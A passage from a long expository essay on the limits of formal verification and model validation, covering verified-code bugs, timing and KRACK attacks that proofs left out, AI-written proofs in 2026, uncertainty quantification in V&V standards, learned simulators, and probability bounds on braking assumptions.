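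Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that the bugs users found in HACL*, a library of verified cryptographic code, were more often in small pieces of handwritten C than in the verified code. Some of those pieces handled the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number. The bugs appeared when people ran the library on kinds of machine that the developers' automatic tests didn't include.

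### Attacks that the models left out

A bug in a shim layer can do harm by accident, but an attacker deliberately looks for whatever the model omits. Attackers have gained the most from models that omit time.

The proofs about seL4 assume that the hardware works as modelled, that the small amount of assembly code and the start-up code are correct, and that devices which can write directly to memory are under control. In 2013 the seL4 researchers published a proof that the kernel prevents programs from passing information to one another unless the system's configuration allows it. They acknowledged that the proof covers what programs can learn from memory and registers, but not what they can learn by timing events.

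A program can use a clock to learn about another program on the same processor because the two share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while the other program runs, and then time how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, and that can depend on a secret. In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) collected 2,000 hours of measurements of such leaks on seL4. They also tested several defences, which worked very well on processors a few generations old but less well on newer ones. The seL4 theorem does not cover these timing leaks, and how much that omission mattered depended on the processor.

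The proof about ARM processors discussed earlier has the same limit. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the proof's model describes what each instruction does to memory and registers but not how long it takes. Anyone who relies on the proof must therefore assume the attacker can't measure time.

Murray and van Oorschot use the Spectre attack as an example of a model omitting something that most people didn't know about. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a table before it reads the entry there. Someone could model this code and prove that it only ever touches the parts of the cache that belong to the table and two other variables. But many processors save time by guessing the outcome of a check and reading ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the entry, but the cache has already changed. Once researchers made this public on 3 January 2018, nobody could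 use the proof to support a claim about those processors. An improved model could include the guessing, but Murray and van Oorschot note that another exotic processor feature could make it inadequate too.

The formal analysis of Wi-Fi security left out a step in the protocol itself. Under the WPA2 standard, a phone and an access point agree on a fresh encryption key by exchanging four messages, called the four-way handshake. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved in a formal logic that the key stays secret and that both sides end up with the same one. Their proof covered the protocol, not the software in any phone. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens described an attack on the handshake, known as KRACK, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

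When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key, which means it starts encrypting with it, and then sends the fourth message. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third, and the phone installs the same key again. This also resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

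The effect takes one line of algebra. WPA2 usually encrypts a packet p by combining it with a string of bits k derived from the key and the counter. The operation, written ⊕, gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If the counter repeats, so does k, and two encrypted packets c₁ and c₂ satisfy

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂,

because k ⊕ k is zero everywhere. An attacker who can guess one packet, which is often easy because much internet traffic is predictable, can work out the other without ever learning the key. So the theorem of 2005 survived the attack. The two sides still agreed on a key and the key was still secret, but the model didn't represent when a device installs it or how often. On Linux and some Android phones the result was even worse, because the software had already erased the key from memory and the second time installed one that consisted entirely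 of zeros.

Vanhoef found the problem while reading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code to check a statement in a different paper. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

Security audits, in which experts review a system without necessarily proving anything about it, can also exclude parts that the system's security depends on. In April 2026, attackers took $292 million from the KelpDAO bridge. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, found that every audited component on the blockchain had worked as specified. The attackers had compromised ordinary computer systems outside the blockchain that the rest of the bridge relied on.

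### Proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026

Until recently only a few programs had proofs of this kind, because each took experts years to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem on 123 widely used open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, written for Google's OSS-Fuzz project. A fuzz test feeds inputs to a library through a particular entry point and checks that nothing crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about every possible input, and Claude wrote the proofs.

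EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

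The proofs concern machine code and not the C source, so they need no assumption about the compiler. That removes the kind of risk that Yang and colleagues documented. They do depend on a model of the processor and of Linux, and on several conditions:

- The processor is a RISC-V, a design much less common in computers and phones than Intel's x86 or ARM.
- The program runs as a single thread, so it never does two things at once.
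- All the library code it needs is built into one file, where most programs load shared libraries when they start.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory, and the hardware makes no errors.

The first and third conditions are false for most copies of these libraries. The security researcher Malte Leip quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM and load the standard C library, glibc, at run time. The theorems don't cover those copies, though the shared source code is a reason to expect fewer crashes there too.

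The specification is also narrow. An image library that decoded every picture in the wrong colours without crashing would satisfy it. Where Claude had to repair a bug first, the theorem holds for the repaired program, so it doesn't cover a computer that still runs the old version.

OpenNET also describes a Python interpreter that Claude wrote, with a proof that it follows a formal description of part of the Python language. The developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, in roughly 850 programs, turned out to be known edge cases.

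*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a small program that includes glibc and runs on x86, the hardware that most servers use. The proof covers the whole run, from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits. Start-up alone is a substantial task, since a plain C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its main part as one built with the simpler library in Anthropic's proofs. Even the routine that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps, against 14 instructions with 4 jumps in the simpler library on RISC-V.

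When a program starts, glibc checks the processor and picks the fastest version of each routine for it. A proof about one version doesn't cover the others, so Leip's theorem assumes the exact processor of the development machine. It also assumes that memory requests to Linux never fail, that glibc has its default settings, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, so it guarantees the outcome only for runs that reach the main part, though it limits what the program may do before then.

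In November 2026, a team at Google applied the method to security. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about the compiled code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. Unlike the Wi-Fi proof of 2005, these proofs connect the protocol's security properties to the code that runs. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which a reader has to trust or check. That is about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but nearly four times the length of the ARM model in which Murray and van Oorschot had to look hard to find the mismatch with ARM's manual.

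In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude describe an existing program in Lean and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the program is correct, because the proofs are about the Lean description rather than the program itself.

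None of these 2026 theorems has failed the way the claims about Wi-Fi did, but they are only weeks old, so the absence of known failures is weak evidence.

### When the false assumption is mathematical

Some theorems depend on unproved mathematical statements. One is the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed around 2000. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every choice of values takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis every method still needs exponential time on the hardest puzzles, at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed number δ greater than zero.

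Computer scientists used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and a stronger version called SETH, to show that many other problems are hard. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, a method for 3-SAT whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. SETH implies ETH, so it is also false.

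This affects a theorem about edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. Known methods take time roughly proportional to n² for two texts of length n. In 2015, Backurs and Indyk published a proof that no method takes time proportional to n^(2−δ), for any fixed δ above zero, unless SETH is false. The proof is correct, but SETH is false, so the theorem holds vacuously and gives no reason to think that edit distance is hard.

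The refutation doesn't show that edit distance is easy. It gives a faster method for 3-SAT, but Backurs and Indyk's argument can't turn that into a faster method for comparing texts, because it works in the opposite direction. The remaining evidence that edit distance is hard is that researchers have looked for a much faster method for decades without finding one.

Physical assumptions can become false over time. Brakes that met their limit last year may miss it after a year of wear, so engineers have to keep measuring them. Regular inspection doesn't help with a mathematical assumption, because its truth never changes. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, it was already false when Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it, and every conclusion that relies on it has less support than people believe.

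Cryptography depends on such assumptions. A typical security proof shows that anyone who breaks a protocol could solve some mathematical problem that people believe is intractable. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Until they or others publish more, people who rely on a security proof outside those standards can't tell whether its assumption is affected.

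### Why the cases give no failure rate

Apart from the two faulty tools that Fonseca and colleagues found, none of these failures involved a wrong step in a proof. Most of the false assumptions were about how something described precisely would interact with something described roughly or not at all, such as a wet runway, a network that repeats packets or a processor that reads ahead. People mostly found these assumptions by examining the real system. They read flight data and source code, timed memory accesses, or ran programs on inputs nobody had planned for.

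These cases don't show how often formally verified systems fail. They are in the literature because something went wrong, and nobody keeps a register of verified systems that have run for years without trouble. The number of known bugs also depends on how hard someone looked. Fonseca and colleagues chose three research prototypes and searched them thoroughly, so their average of about five bugs per system applies only to those prototypes and that search. The 105.8 million fuzzing runs of lean-zip don't give a failure rate for its verified code either, because fuzzing uses inputs meant to trigger bugs rather than inputs that resemble the files people compress.

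It is also unclear which cases count as failures of verification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop speaking of verified software and instead say which properties of a program someone has verified. By that usage, the crash in lean-zip's archive reader isn't a failure of verification, because no theorem covered it, though a user whose program crashed might count it as one. Warsaw would be even harder to classify, since nobody had verified the braking software.

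Yang and colleagues made a close to fair comparison by testing CompCert with the same kind of random programs as its competitors. The competitors' optimisers produced wrong code, while CompCert's verified passes didn't. This is evidence that the proof removed a kind of error that is otherwise common in compilers. The tests don't measure how often ordinary programmers would have met such errors, because ordinary programmers don't write random programs.

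## How experiments support a model

A false assumption about landings was discovered only when Lufthansa flight 2904 ran off the runway. Validation means comparing a model with measurements to find such mistakes before anyone depends on the model. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argued that engineers can check with high confidence whether a program solves its equations correctly, and that the major bottleneck is validation, or finding out whether the equations describe the physical events.

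### From intended use to domain of validity

No model is accurate about everything. A train model can predict stopping distance well and still be useless for predicting how hot the brakes get, so engineers start by stating what they will use the model for. Suppose a railway wants to know how far from a signal the onboard computer must apply the brakes. This decision depends on the stopping distance, which engineers call the quantity of interest. The railway also needs a tolerance, the largest error in that number it can accept. The US National Research Council's chapter *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) defines validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within this tolerance of the model's prediction.

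*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a short course from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes a hierarchy of experiments that runs from single components to the whole system. For the train, engineers might press brake pads against a spinning wheel in a laboratory, then stop a single carriage, and finally stop a full train on the line. Component tests are cheap, so engineers can run many of them, and they help locate the fault when something goes wrong with the full train. But the full train can have problems even when each component works well. For example, compressed air takes time to travel along a brake pipe, so the last carriage of a long train may start braking later than the first, which no test of a single carriage would reveal.

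The test conditions should resemble the intended use. ASME's example is a model of city traffic, which engineers should check against data from rush hour rather than from a quiet Sunday morning. The train should likewise be tested on greasy autumn rails as well as dry ones.

When only a few test stops are possible, the National Research Council committee advises repeating some under identical conditions rather than spreading them over as many speeds as possible, unless engineers already know how much the measurements vary. Ten stops from 40 m/s show how much the stopping distance varies when nothing in the model has changed. If each stop started from a different speed, that variation would be mixed with the model's own errors. Repetition doesn't expose a mistake that all the tests share, though, such as a stopwatch that always runs slow.

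The last step is to mark the *domain of validity*, which NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines as the region enclosing all the inputs for which the model's results compare favourably with the data. Any such region includes conditions nobody tested, because each test covers a single point. For example, if a train changes from electric to friction braking at 30 m/s, the model could match its behaviour at 25 and 35 m/s but not in between.

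The committee found that simply declaring a model "validated" is unjustified. A proper statement specifies the quantity, the accuracy and the domain, as in "For this type of train, at 20 to 45 m/s on level track, the model predicts the stopping distance to within 60 metres."

### Fitting a model and testing it

Suppose the braking model, with b = 1 m/s², predicts that a train will stop from 40 m/s in 800 metres, but the real train takes 820. An engineer can make the model predict 820 metres by setting b to 40² / (2 × 820) ≈ 0.976 m/s². This is *calibration*, which means adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with data. Calibration is a legitimate way to find b, but the resulting agreement is not evidence for the model, because the engineer chose b to produce it.

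The engineer may also have corrected the wrong thing. Perhaps the brakes do deliver 1 m/s² but take half a second to act, which adds 20 metres at this speed. The two explanations agree about the test stop and disagree about every other speed:

| Speed | Stopping distance with b = 0.976 and no delay | Stopping distance with b = 1 and a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 51 m | 55 m |
| 20 m/s | 205 m | 210 m |
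| 40 m/s | 820 m | 820 m |
| 60 m/s | 1,845 m | 1,830 m |

If the delay is the real cause, the calibrated model is accurate at 40 m/s but predicts stops that are too short at lower speeds and too long at higher ones. A few careful stops from 10 m/s would show which explanation is better. This would be validation, because it tests the model on data that wasn't used to fit it.

It takes discipline to keep calibration data separate from test data. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes a common procedure among groundwater modellers. They divide their measurements into two parts, tune the model on the first and test it on the second. The model usually fits the second part poorly, so they tune it again until it fits that part as well. The second part has then become calibration data, and no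 data remain for testing the model, although the modellers may still report that it passed.

Some researchers later checked how the forecasts of such models had turned out. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five of these follow-up studies, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately, although they had matched the past well. In some cases the modellers had misunderstood the underground system, and in others conditions such as the climate had changed unexpectedly. Several had calibrated their models on records too short to include the range of natural conditions. Five studies are too few to give a failure rate.

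### Measuring the disagreement

A difference of 20 metres between prediction and measurement could come from the model, but it could also come from the tape measure. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), which engineers know as V&V 20, gives a method for telling how much of the difference to attribute to the model. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), a meeting in Lisbon on errors in fluid simulations, set out a simplified version of it. Let S be the simulated value and D the measured one. The comparison error is

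E = S − D.

Four separate errors contribute to it:

E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D.

The first, δ_model, is the error in the model's equations, which is what the engineers want to know. The numerical error δ_num arises because a computer solves the equations approximately, for example in small time steps. The input error δ_input comes from wrong parameter values, such as a slightly wrong braking rate, and δ_D is the error in the measurement. Nobody knows the last three, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the three are independent, their uncertainties combine as

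u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D².

The result, u_val, is the validation uncertainty. It is smaller than the plain sum of the three because independent errors seldom all have the same sign.

For the train, take S = 800 m and D = 820 m. Suppose the numerical uncertainty is 2 metres, the input uncertainty 15 metres (since the engineers know the braking rate only to within about 2%), and the measurement uncertainty 10 metres. Then

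E = 800 − 820 = −20 m,

u_val = √(2² + 15² + 10²) = √329 ≈ 18 m.

The best estimate of the model's error is therefore −20 metres. A negative error is dangerous because it means the model understates the stopping distance. The evidence that the error is negative is fairly weak. If the errors follow a bell curve, ASME takes E ± 2u_val as the range that contains the model's error with 95% probability. Here that range is −56 to +16 metres, so the model might be perfect or even slightly too cautious. On the same assumption, the probability that it understates the distance is about 86%.

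This analysis treats the 2, 15 and 10 metres as standard uncertainties, which describe the typical size of an error. The Lisbon workshop instead used wider limits that each cover 95% of cases. If the three figures were 95% limits, the range would be −38 to −2 metres, and the engineers could be 95% confident that the model understates the distance. Readers can't tell whether that conclusion holds unless the validation report states which convention it uses.

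The formula also shows which uncertainties are most worth reducing. Uncertainty in the braking rate accounts for about two thirds of u_val². Eliminating numerical error would hardly change u_val. Cutting the input and measurement uncertainties to 5 metres each would reduce it to about 7 metres. If the difference remained 20 metres, the range would then be −35 to −5 metres.

The simple formula fails when the same fault affects both the simulation and the measurement. Suppose a wheel sensor supplies the starting speed for the simulation, and engineers also add up its readings to get the measured distance. If the sensor reads 1% high, D comes out about 8 metres too long. S comes out about 16 metres too long, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The two errors partly cancel in E, leaving about 8 metres, but the formula would give √(16² + 8²) ≈ 18 metres. The full standard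 has procedures for such cases.

*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) explains that V&V 20 estimates a model's error without judging whether that error meets anyone's requirements. A railway that brakes 60 metres early as a precaution can tolerate a model that understates stopping distance by 56 metres, but one that allows only 30 metres can't yet rely on the model, even though the error may turn out to be zero.

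The National Research Council committee prefers to estimate the model's error, with its range, and compare that with the tolerance. It advises against running a statistical test and accepting the model if the data don't contradict it, because careless measurement makes such a test easier to pass. If D were uncertain by 100 metres, almost any model would pass. With thousands of precise stops, the test would lead engineers to reject a model that is wrong by half a metre, even though it is accurate enough for setting the brakes.

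### How much evidence a decision needs

A railway needs stronger evidence to use a simulation for setting braking distances than to use the same simulation for planning its timetable. NASA first published its standard for models and simulations in 2008, after reviews that followed the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The standard grades each use of a model on two five-step scales. One is the consequence of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death or permanent disability. The other is the model's influence on the decision, which depends on what other information the decision-makers have. The influence is "controlling" if the model is their only source of information and "negligible" if they have ample test data from the real system.

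NASA combines the two scales in a grid with three colours. A project in the red area is a clear candidate for following the standard in full. In the yellow area, managers and the agency's technical authority decide together whether to apply the standard, and in the green area there is no pressing reason to apply it. A decision that could kill someone is red if the model's influence is moderate or greater, but yellow if tests of the real system supply most of the information.

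NASA also grades the validation evidence:

| Level | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 4 | All the model's outputs match data from the real system, over its full range and in its real environment |
| 3 | All key outputs match data from the real system in a representative environment |
| 2 | Key outputs match data from a sufficiently similar system |
| 1 | The idea behind the model addresses the problem and compares favourably with whatever reference information exists |
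| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

The project sets the minimum level according to how critical the use is. NASA grades other factors separately, including the quality of the data and how well the program was checked. It warns against combining the grades, because excellent software can't make up for missing test data.

The two scales create a difficulty for anyone who builds something new, because the decisions that depend most on a model are often the ones with the least evidence behind it. A model has the greatest influence when no test data exist from the real system in its real environment. Level 4 requires those data, and a spacecraft that has never flown can't supply them.

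ASME's V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, also starts from consequence and influence. It calls their combination "model risk" and requires more rigorous evidence as that risk rises. If a simulation is the only evidence that a heart valve won't crack, it needs much stronger support than one that helps engineers choose which valve to test first. ASME (2026) lists V&V 40 among the standards that companies can use when they submit simulations to regulators, which have their own certification rules.

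### Outside the tested range

ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* describes the society's methods as measuring accuracy "for specified variables at specified validation points". A model is often intended for use under conditions other than those at the validation points.

Forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are easy to check because the weather service can compare each one with a thermometer the next day. In records from Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of daily highs fell within 6°F of the official forecast. For a forecast that just repeated the previous day's high, the same share fell within 14°F. People can trust those figures for an ordinary day without understanding the weather service's equations.

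The National Research Council committee illustrates the hard case with a tower 60 metres high. Experimenters drop a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from various heights, twelve drops in all, and use the times to calibrate a model with gravity and air resistance. They then use the model to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, though they have dropped neither a softball nor anything from that height. The softball's size and density lie between those of the three tested balls, which gives some reason to trust the prediction. But its surface is different, and the model doesn't include surface effects. The committee considers it an open question how much to widen the stated uncertainty to allow for this. Researchers still face this kind of problem. PyUncertainNumber's *VV&UQ framework* describes a 2026 challenge in which teams had to judge how well an aerodynamics program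 predicts when the experimental data are scarce and imprecise.

How far a model holds beyond its data depends on what its terms represent. The committee also tried a cruder model that ignores air resistance and instead adds a correction proportional to the height of the drop, with a factor that depends on the ball's size and density. It reproduces the tower data well. But a real ball in a long fall approaches a steady speed, at which air resistance balances gravity, and the cruder model doesn't reproduce this. The error hardly matters up to 60 metres, but it makes the prediction worthless for a drop from a much greater height. The model with air resistance holds for higher drops because its extra term represents a physical cause that continues to act above 60 metres.

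Even a model with excellent physics and two centuries of successful use has a limit of this kind. The incompressible Navier–Stokes equations are the standard description of flowing water and of air at moderate speeds:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f, ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ρ its density, ν its viscosity, and f any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The second is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed.

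Mathematicians long wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth in this model must remain smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it need not. As Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the speed can become infinite, which mathematicians call blow-up, under a smooth outside force f. In that theorem f isn't zero, so the blow-up might depend on a specially designed push. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that the fluid's own motion can cause blow-up with f = 0, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The unforced theorem is stronger because a zero force is also smooth.

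Both proofs are correct, but neither implies that water in a pipe can reach infinite speed, because the model stops being valid before that point. Engineers usually treat air as incompressible up to about 100 m/s, roughly a third of the speed of sound. Well before the speed in the model becomes infinite, a real gas compresses and heats up, so the condition ∇·u = 0 no longer holds. The equations also treat a fluid as continuous, an assumption that fails once the flow varies over distances comparable to the spacing of its molecules.

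The theorems matter to people who simulate fluids because they show that a calculation can start well within the range where the equations apply and then leave it, even if the equations and inputs stay the same. Engineers therefore have to check that the computed speeds stay within that range, as well as checking the starting conditions.

### The objection that nobody can validate a model

Oreskes and colleagues object to the word "validation". They wrote about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which American agencies were using to assess a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. One of those agencies, the Department of Energy, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

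Part of the objection is a point of logic. Suppose someone promises to stay home tomorrow if it rains. Finding them at home doesn't show that it is raining, because they might have stayed in anyway. Similarly, a good match with the data doesn't show that a model is good, even though a good model would match. The two explanations of the 820-metre stop are an example of this.

Natural systems are also open. Influences from outside the model can always affect them, and nobody knows all the inputs. Rock, for instance, varies from metre to metre, and measuring it everywhere would mean digging it up. Oreskes and colleagues cite Fetzer's attack on program verification and conclude, in the same words he used, that establishing that a model represents the actual processes in a real system is "not even a theoretical possibility". Modellers can still confirm a model by degrees, and confirmation grows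 with the number and variety of successful tests. Oreskes and colleagues would rather call a model's performance good, fair or poor than call the model valid, because "validated" discourages further questions.

Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) accepts the warning about overconfidence, but also argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose rather than try to confirm that it is true. There is little point in gathering evidence that a model is true, since scientists usually know from the start that its deliberate simplifications make it false. On one of her definitions, a model is adequate if a given type of use, which includes the people, their method and the circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, forecasters might need to predict whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level within 48 hours. A model can be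 adequate for that even if it gets many other things about hurricanes wrong, but it may be inadequate when used by people who feed it poorer data.

Oreskes and colleagues regard errors that cancel as a trap, because they make a faulty model look correct and nobody can tell, whereas Parker holds that a model whose errors reliably cancel can be adequate. The calibrated train model, which uses b = 0.976 in place of a delay, supports both views. It is adequate for trains that always brake from 40 m/s but misleading for trains that brake from 10 m/s, because the errors no longer cancel at that speed.

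Some of the Yucca Mountain analysts had already made a version of this reply, claiming only that their models were "adequate" for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues answered in 1994 that this assumes the regulations are themselves adequate, and elsewhere they ask who decides what is acceptable. A practical difficulty also arises when the people who gather evidence don't know how it will be used. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) makes this point about data on microbes, which one group of scientists produces and another uses. Similarly, a brake-test record made for a maintenance department could lack information that a signalling engineer needs.

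The reply seems convincing for a train, because the purpose is clear and engineers can test the model directly by stopping trains, and can repeat the tests every year. Nobody can run a direct test for a waste store that must stay sealed for thousands of years. Parker acknowledges that evidence from other situations may then give only weak support, and suggests that modellers consider a more modest purpose, such as finding out what could happen instead of what will. The National Research Council committee adds that demanding proof of a model's accuracy before using it can also do harm. For example, people who refused to act on a tsunami model until someone had proved it correct would stay on the beach.

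### Simulators that learn from data

In all these examples, people wrote the equations. A learned simulator, which AI researchers usually call a world model, predicts from patterns in recorded data, such as video or sensor readings. Developers use learned simulators to train and test robots because a simulated crash damages nothing. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* points out that an error in the simulator can spread to every machine trained in it and every certificate that relies on it. The paper concludes that whoever deploys the machine must first establish that the simulator is valid for the intended use.

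Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, survey AI agents that write programs for robots and test them largely in simulation. They find that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in a simulator also works on the real robot. The judgement of success can also be wrong. One benchmark tested thirteen AI systems on judging from images whether a robot had completed its task. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. In V&V 20's terms, this is a large uncertainty in D, which limits what any comparison can show about the simulator.

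Learned simulators also have a weakness that even a lot of data may not fix. Suppose the recordings come from drivers who brake earlier in the rain. A simulator could learn that trains stop comfortably before the signal on wet days, which is true of the recordings, and then predict a safe stop for a computer that brakes late in the rain. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what usually happens from knowing what would happen if someone changed the conditions. She notes that learned simulators often omit operating limits and assumptions, and so cannot take them into account.

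*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a test for simulators that control equipment such as power grids or cooling systems. For every action, the simulator must either predict the result within a certified tolerance or report that it can't. It fails if it makes a confident prediction outside its domain of validity, however good its average accuracy. Ghosh considers an ordinary confidence score insufficient, because a simulator can assign a high score to a wrong prediction.

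Both halves of this demand have older examples. In 1991 Turk and Pentland built a face recognition program that described each picture as a mixture of standard face patterns, rebuilt the picture from that description, and measured the difference between the two. Faces came back nearly intact but other pictures didn't, so a large difference was a sign that the program was outside its domain. In the early 2010s, researchers controlled a data centre's cooling with a simplified model based on measurements at about a hundred points. They worked out in advance how large the model's errors could be, and used that bound to decide when the controller could rely on a prediction.

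Neither technique carries over directly. A learned simulator can reproduce its input perfectly and still predict the wrong consequence, so the 1991 check would miss some failures. The bounds in the tradition behind the data-centre model depended on constants that engineers had fitted at one site and couldn't reuse at another, and Ghosh acknowledges that these bounds held only for seconds ahead. An error bound is itself a claim about a real system, and someone has to establish by experiment where it holds. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard, but certifying large learned simulators in this way is still a research goal.

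## What uncertainty about the model does to a guarantee

Even after many test stops, engineers can't predict exactly how hard a train will brake. They can still prove something useful if the theorem allows for what they don't know. How they account for it depends on the kind of uncertainty.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

*Chance variation*, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty, remains no matter how well people understand a process. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, even after watching many tosses. A train's braking rate also varies a little from stop to stop because of moisture, dirt and load.

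*Ignorance of a parameter* shrinks as people collect data. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, points out that a real coin may be slightly unfair. Its probability of heads is then a fixed but unknown number that people can estimate by tossing the coin many times. The average braking rate of a new type of train is the same kind of number.

*Doubt about the model's form* concerns the equations, whatever numbers go into them. If the brakes act after a delay and the model has no delay, a more precise braking rate doesn't correct the error. In *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, Mendizábal Sanz (2024) writes the true value of a quantity as the model's result plus a bias. Engineers can estimate the bias where they have measurements, but a guarantee often has to cover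 conditions where they have none.

*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can attach a justified probability. For example, engineers can list an oil spill on the rails in front of a signal as a possible event, but they have no records from which to calculate how likely it is at that signal.

### How likely an assumption is to fail

Suppose the braking rate varies from stop to stop, with an average of 1.0 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². To be cautious, the engineers prove that the train stops in time if it brakes at 0.7 m/s² or more. At 40 m/s, the computer must then apply the brakes 1,143 metres before the limit, instead of the 800 metres needed at the average rate. If the other assumptions hold, the train can overrun only when its braking rate falls below 0.7 m/s².

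If the braking rate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, this happens in 0.13% of stops, or about one in 740, because 0.7 is three standard deviations below the average. But the average and standard deviation don't determine the shape of a distribution. *Cantelli's inequality* holds for every shape. It states that the probability of a result at least k standard deviations below the average is at most

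1 / (1 + k²),

which is 10% for k = 3.

The proof is short. Let Y be the shortfall, 1.0 minus the braking rate. Its average is 0 and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 0.01. For any positive number t, a shortfall of at least 0.3 makes (Y + t)² at least (0.3 + t)². The average of (Y + t)² is 0.01 + t². A quantity that is never negative can't reach a given level with a probability greater than its average divided by that level. The probability is therefore at most

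(0.01 + t²) / (0.3 + t)²,

and t = 1/30 gives the lowest value, 0.1.

A real railway could come close to this limit. Suppose fallen leaves make the rails greasy on one day in ten. If trains brake at just under 0.7 on those days and at about 1.03 on all others, the average is still 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.1, yet nearly 10% of stops violate the assumption.

The table shows how much the answer depends on what the engineers know.

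| What the engineers know about the braking rate | Chance that it is below 0.7 m/s² |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, average 1.0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.13% |
| Normal distribution, average between 0.95 and 1.05, standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.12 | 0.0006% to 1.9% |
| Average 1.0, standard deviation 0.1, any shape | Up to 10% |
| It lies between 0.5 and 1.5 | Anything from 0 to 100% |

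The second row combines chance variation with ignorance of two parameters. Analysts call the envelope around all the distributions that remain possible a P-box.

In the last row, the answer would be 20% if every value between 0.5 and 1.5 were equally likely. Mendizábal Sanz warns that this assumption replaces the interval with a completely different model, because a uniform distribution contains information that an interval lacks. Experts disagree about whether to make the assumption. Some believe that probabilities can represent any state of knowledge, while others think scarce information calls for a simpler description.

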